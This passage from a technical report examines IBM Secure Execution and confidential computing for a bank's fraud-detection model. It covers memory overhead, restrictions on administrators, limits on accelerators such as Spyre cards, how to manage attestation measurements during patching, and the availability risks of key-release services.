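There seem to be no comparable public measurements for Secure Execution, and Intel's figures don't apply to it. From the z16 on, IBM's mainframes encrypt all memory whether or not a guest is protected, so any overhead from encryption affects ordinary guests too. libvirt's *Protected Virtualization on s390* explains that Secure Execution still needs bounce buffers for disk and network traffic. The fraud model reads only a few transactions per request, so copying data through these buffers should add little delay.

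Small memory pages may add more overhead. According to Red Hat's *Huge page backing for secure execution guests*, mainframes up to the z16 can give protected guests only 4-kilobyte pages, although larger pages would reduce the processor's workload. Newer hardware allows one-megabyte pages, but Red Hat's development ticket lists half of the software work as still to do.

A protected guest also needs more memory. In an example from IBM, bounce buffers take 512 megabytes and unlocking the encrypted disk takes about 271. The guest also reserves memory to record its own crashes, which doubles the total to about 1.6 gigabytes. That is roughly 600 times the size of the fraud model's weights, though small for a mainframe. IBM suggests deriving the disk key differently to reduce the memory needed.

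The restrictions on administrators affect daily work more. IBM's *What you should know* still lists everything that the 2024 manual ruled out.

| What the host can't do | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|
| Move a running guest to another machine | Staff must stop the guest and restart it elsewhere |
| Save a guest to disk and restore it | The guest must boot and load the model again |
| Take a memory dump | The guest has to record its own crashes, which may fail if it freezes |
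| Reclaim memory that a guest isn't using | Fewer guests fit on one host |
| Pass PCI devices through to a guest | The guest can't use many kinds of add-on card |

Losing live migration matters most when the host needs a security fix. Fixing a flaw like PwnEscape normally requires restarting the host, and the bank can't move its running protected guests to another machine first. It can restart them on another machine, but IBM requires that machine to support Secure Execution. If it is a different mainframe, the owner must also have prepared the guest for it in advance.

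For the fraud model, the bank can avoid an interruption by running two copies on separate hosts. Each request contains the transactions that the model needs, so staff can send all requests to one copy while they restart the other copy's host. This requires spare capacity. The bank should also test in advance whether the backup machine can decrypt the boot image, using a command that IBM added in 2025 for this purpose.

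### Accelerators in protected guests

Secure Execution guests still can't use Spyre cards, which KVM guests reach through PCI pass-through, as BD and colleagues show. QEMU's *Protected Virtualization on s390x* confirms that protected guests don't support pass-through devices. A bank that wants to serve a large language model on a mainframe must therefore choose between Secure Execution and Spyre. z/VM guests can also use the cards, but without Secure Execution.

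IBM has made an exception for one type of card, the Crypto Express, which performs cryptographic operations and protects keys. Protected guests on a z16 have been able to use these cards since 2024. The ultravisor uses a secret to tie part of a card to one guest, and the host's operators can't use that part afterwards. IBM (2026) published a white paper on the feature in June. Something similar might be possible for Spyre, but running a language model would require sending its weights and customers' data to the card, so the card would need to protect much more than a few keys.

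The AI accelerator on the processor chip probably works in a protected guest. Programs reach it through a processor instruction, so the guest needs no attached device. The QEMU source code in a repository run by Automotive Grade Linux lists the processor features unavailable in protected guests, and the accelerator isn't among them. IBM has also advertised a session on using the on-chip accelerator alongside confidential computing, and an IBM product page advertises "integrated AI and cryptographic acceleration" for confidential workloads. This marketing is weak evidence, and no public technical document seems to confirm that the accelerator works in a protected guest. A bank can find out by compiling its fraud model for the accelerator and timing it in a protected guest.

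The fraud model can therefore probably have both protection and acceleration. A small language model could run in a protected guest without a Spyre card, but the bank would have to test whether it was fast enough. For a large language model, the bank could use Spyre and trust the host, or move the model to confidential GPUs on another server.

Phoeniqs' *Advancing Confidential AI with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes a pilot system that combines the two kinds of machine, with a key-release service in a Secure Execution guest and the language model on AMD servers that have NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The pilot ran a small Granite model on a GPU, but Phoeniqs said protected GPU containers in OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, would come in the near future. This arrangement would also send customers' data off the mainframe, which many banks want to avoid.

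### Keeping the measurements current

Almost every patch changes the measurements that attestation checks. A new Linux kernel changes the guest's measurement, even if the update fixes only one line of code. New firmware or GPU drivers can change others. The owner can avoid locking out its own guests by making each change in this order:

1. Build and test the new image, and record its measurements.
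2. Add them to the key service's policy, next to the old ones.
3. Restart the guests one at a time with the new image.
4. Remove the old measurements once no guest needs them.

If staff skip the second step, every guest they update will fail attestation and start without its model. The fourth step protects the bank from someone restarting a vulnerable old version. Until staff complete it, the policy has to accept every combination of approved versions, which means eight combinations if the guest image, the processor firmware and the GPU software have two approved versions each.

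On IBM Z, the owner also has to seal each new boot image. If the image contains the disk passphrase, the build system must handle that passphrase for every routine patch. Launchpad's *KVM*, an entry in Ubuntu's development tracker, notes that IBM's retrievable secrets avoid this and simplify updates.

Patching is harder when the model's owner and the server's operator are different companies. If the owner requires particular firmware versions and the operator installs a new one before the owner approves it, a guest that needs a key from the owner may fail at its next restart, perhaps weeks later. The two companies need to agree on how much notice the operator gives and how quickly the owner responds.

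Verification tools can also lag behind new hardware. Schambach and colleagues used Trustee, an open-source verifier that didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements, so they skipped the unknown ones. They also skipped Intel's signature check because their test server was a pre-production model. Skipping these checks was reasonable in a speed test, but a bank that skipped them in production could accept unapproved firmware.

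### When the key service is down

Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX guest and its GPU, with the verifier on the same machine and Intel's certificates already stored there. A real system would add some network delay, but a second or two hardly matters for a model that takes minutes to load.

Availability is the larger concern. A guest that already has its key can usually continue through an outage, because the decrypted model is in its memory. But a guest that restarts during the outage can't get the key again, and the bank can't add guests to handle a busy period. The bank may therefore not notice the outage until a host crashes and the bank can't replace the lost guests.

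Key release can depend on several services, such as the owner's key service, Intel's certificate service and NVIDIA's services for reference measurements and revoked certificates. If a guest needs three services to start, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, all three are up at the same time about 99.7% of the time, so the guest can't start for about 26 hours a year. Storing copies of the certificates and measurements reduces the dependence on outside services, but an old copy may not show that a chip maker has since revoked a key. The bank has to decide how old a copy it will accept.

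There seem to be no public reports of a serious outage caused by a failure in key release, though companies don't always publish the causes of outages. A bank can prepare by running key services at two sites and keeping a spare copy of the model loaded. It should also decide in advance how to handle payments when fraud scores are unavailable, for example by applying fixed rules and holding the largest payments for review. Otherwise, staff under pressure may turn off the attestation check to restore service and forget to turn it back on.

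A sealed Secure Execution guest avoids the problem because it needs no key service to start. This also makes it a good place to run a key service, as in Phoeniqs' pilot. After a site-wide power failure, the sealed guest can start first and then release keys to the other guests, whereas a key service that depended on another key service could not start until the other one did. The guest loses this advantage if the owner sends the disk passphrase only after attestation.
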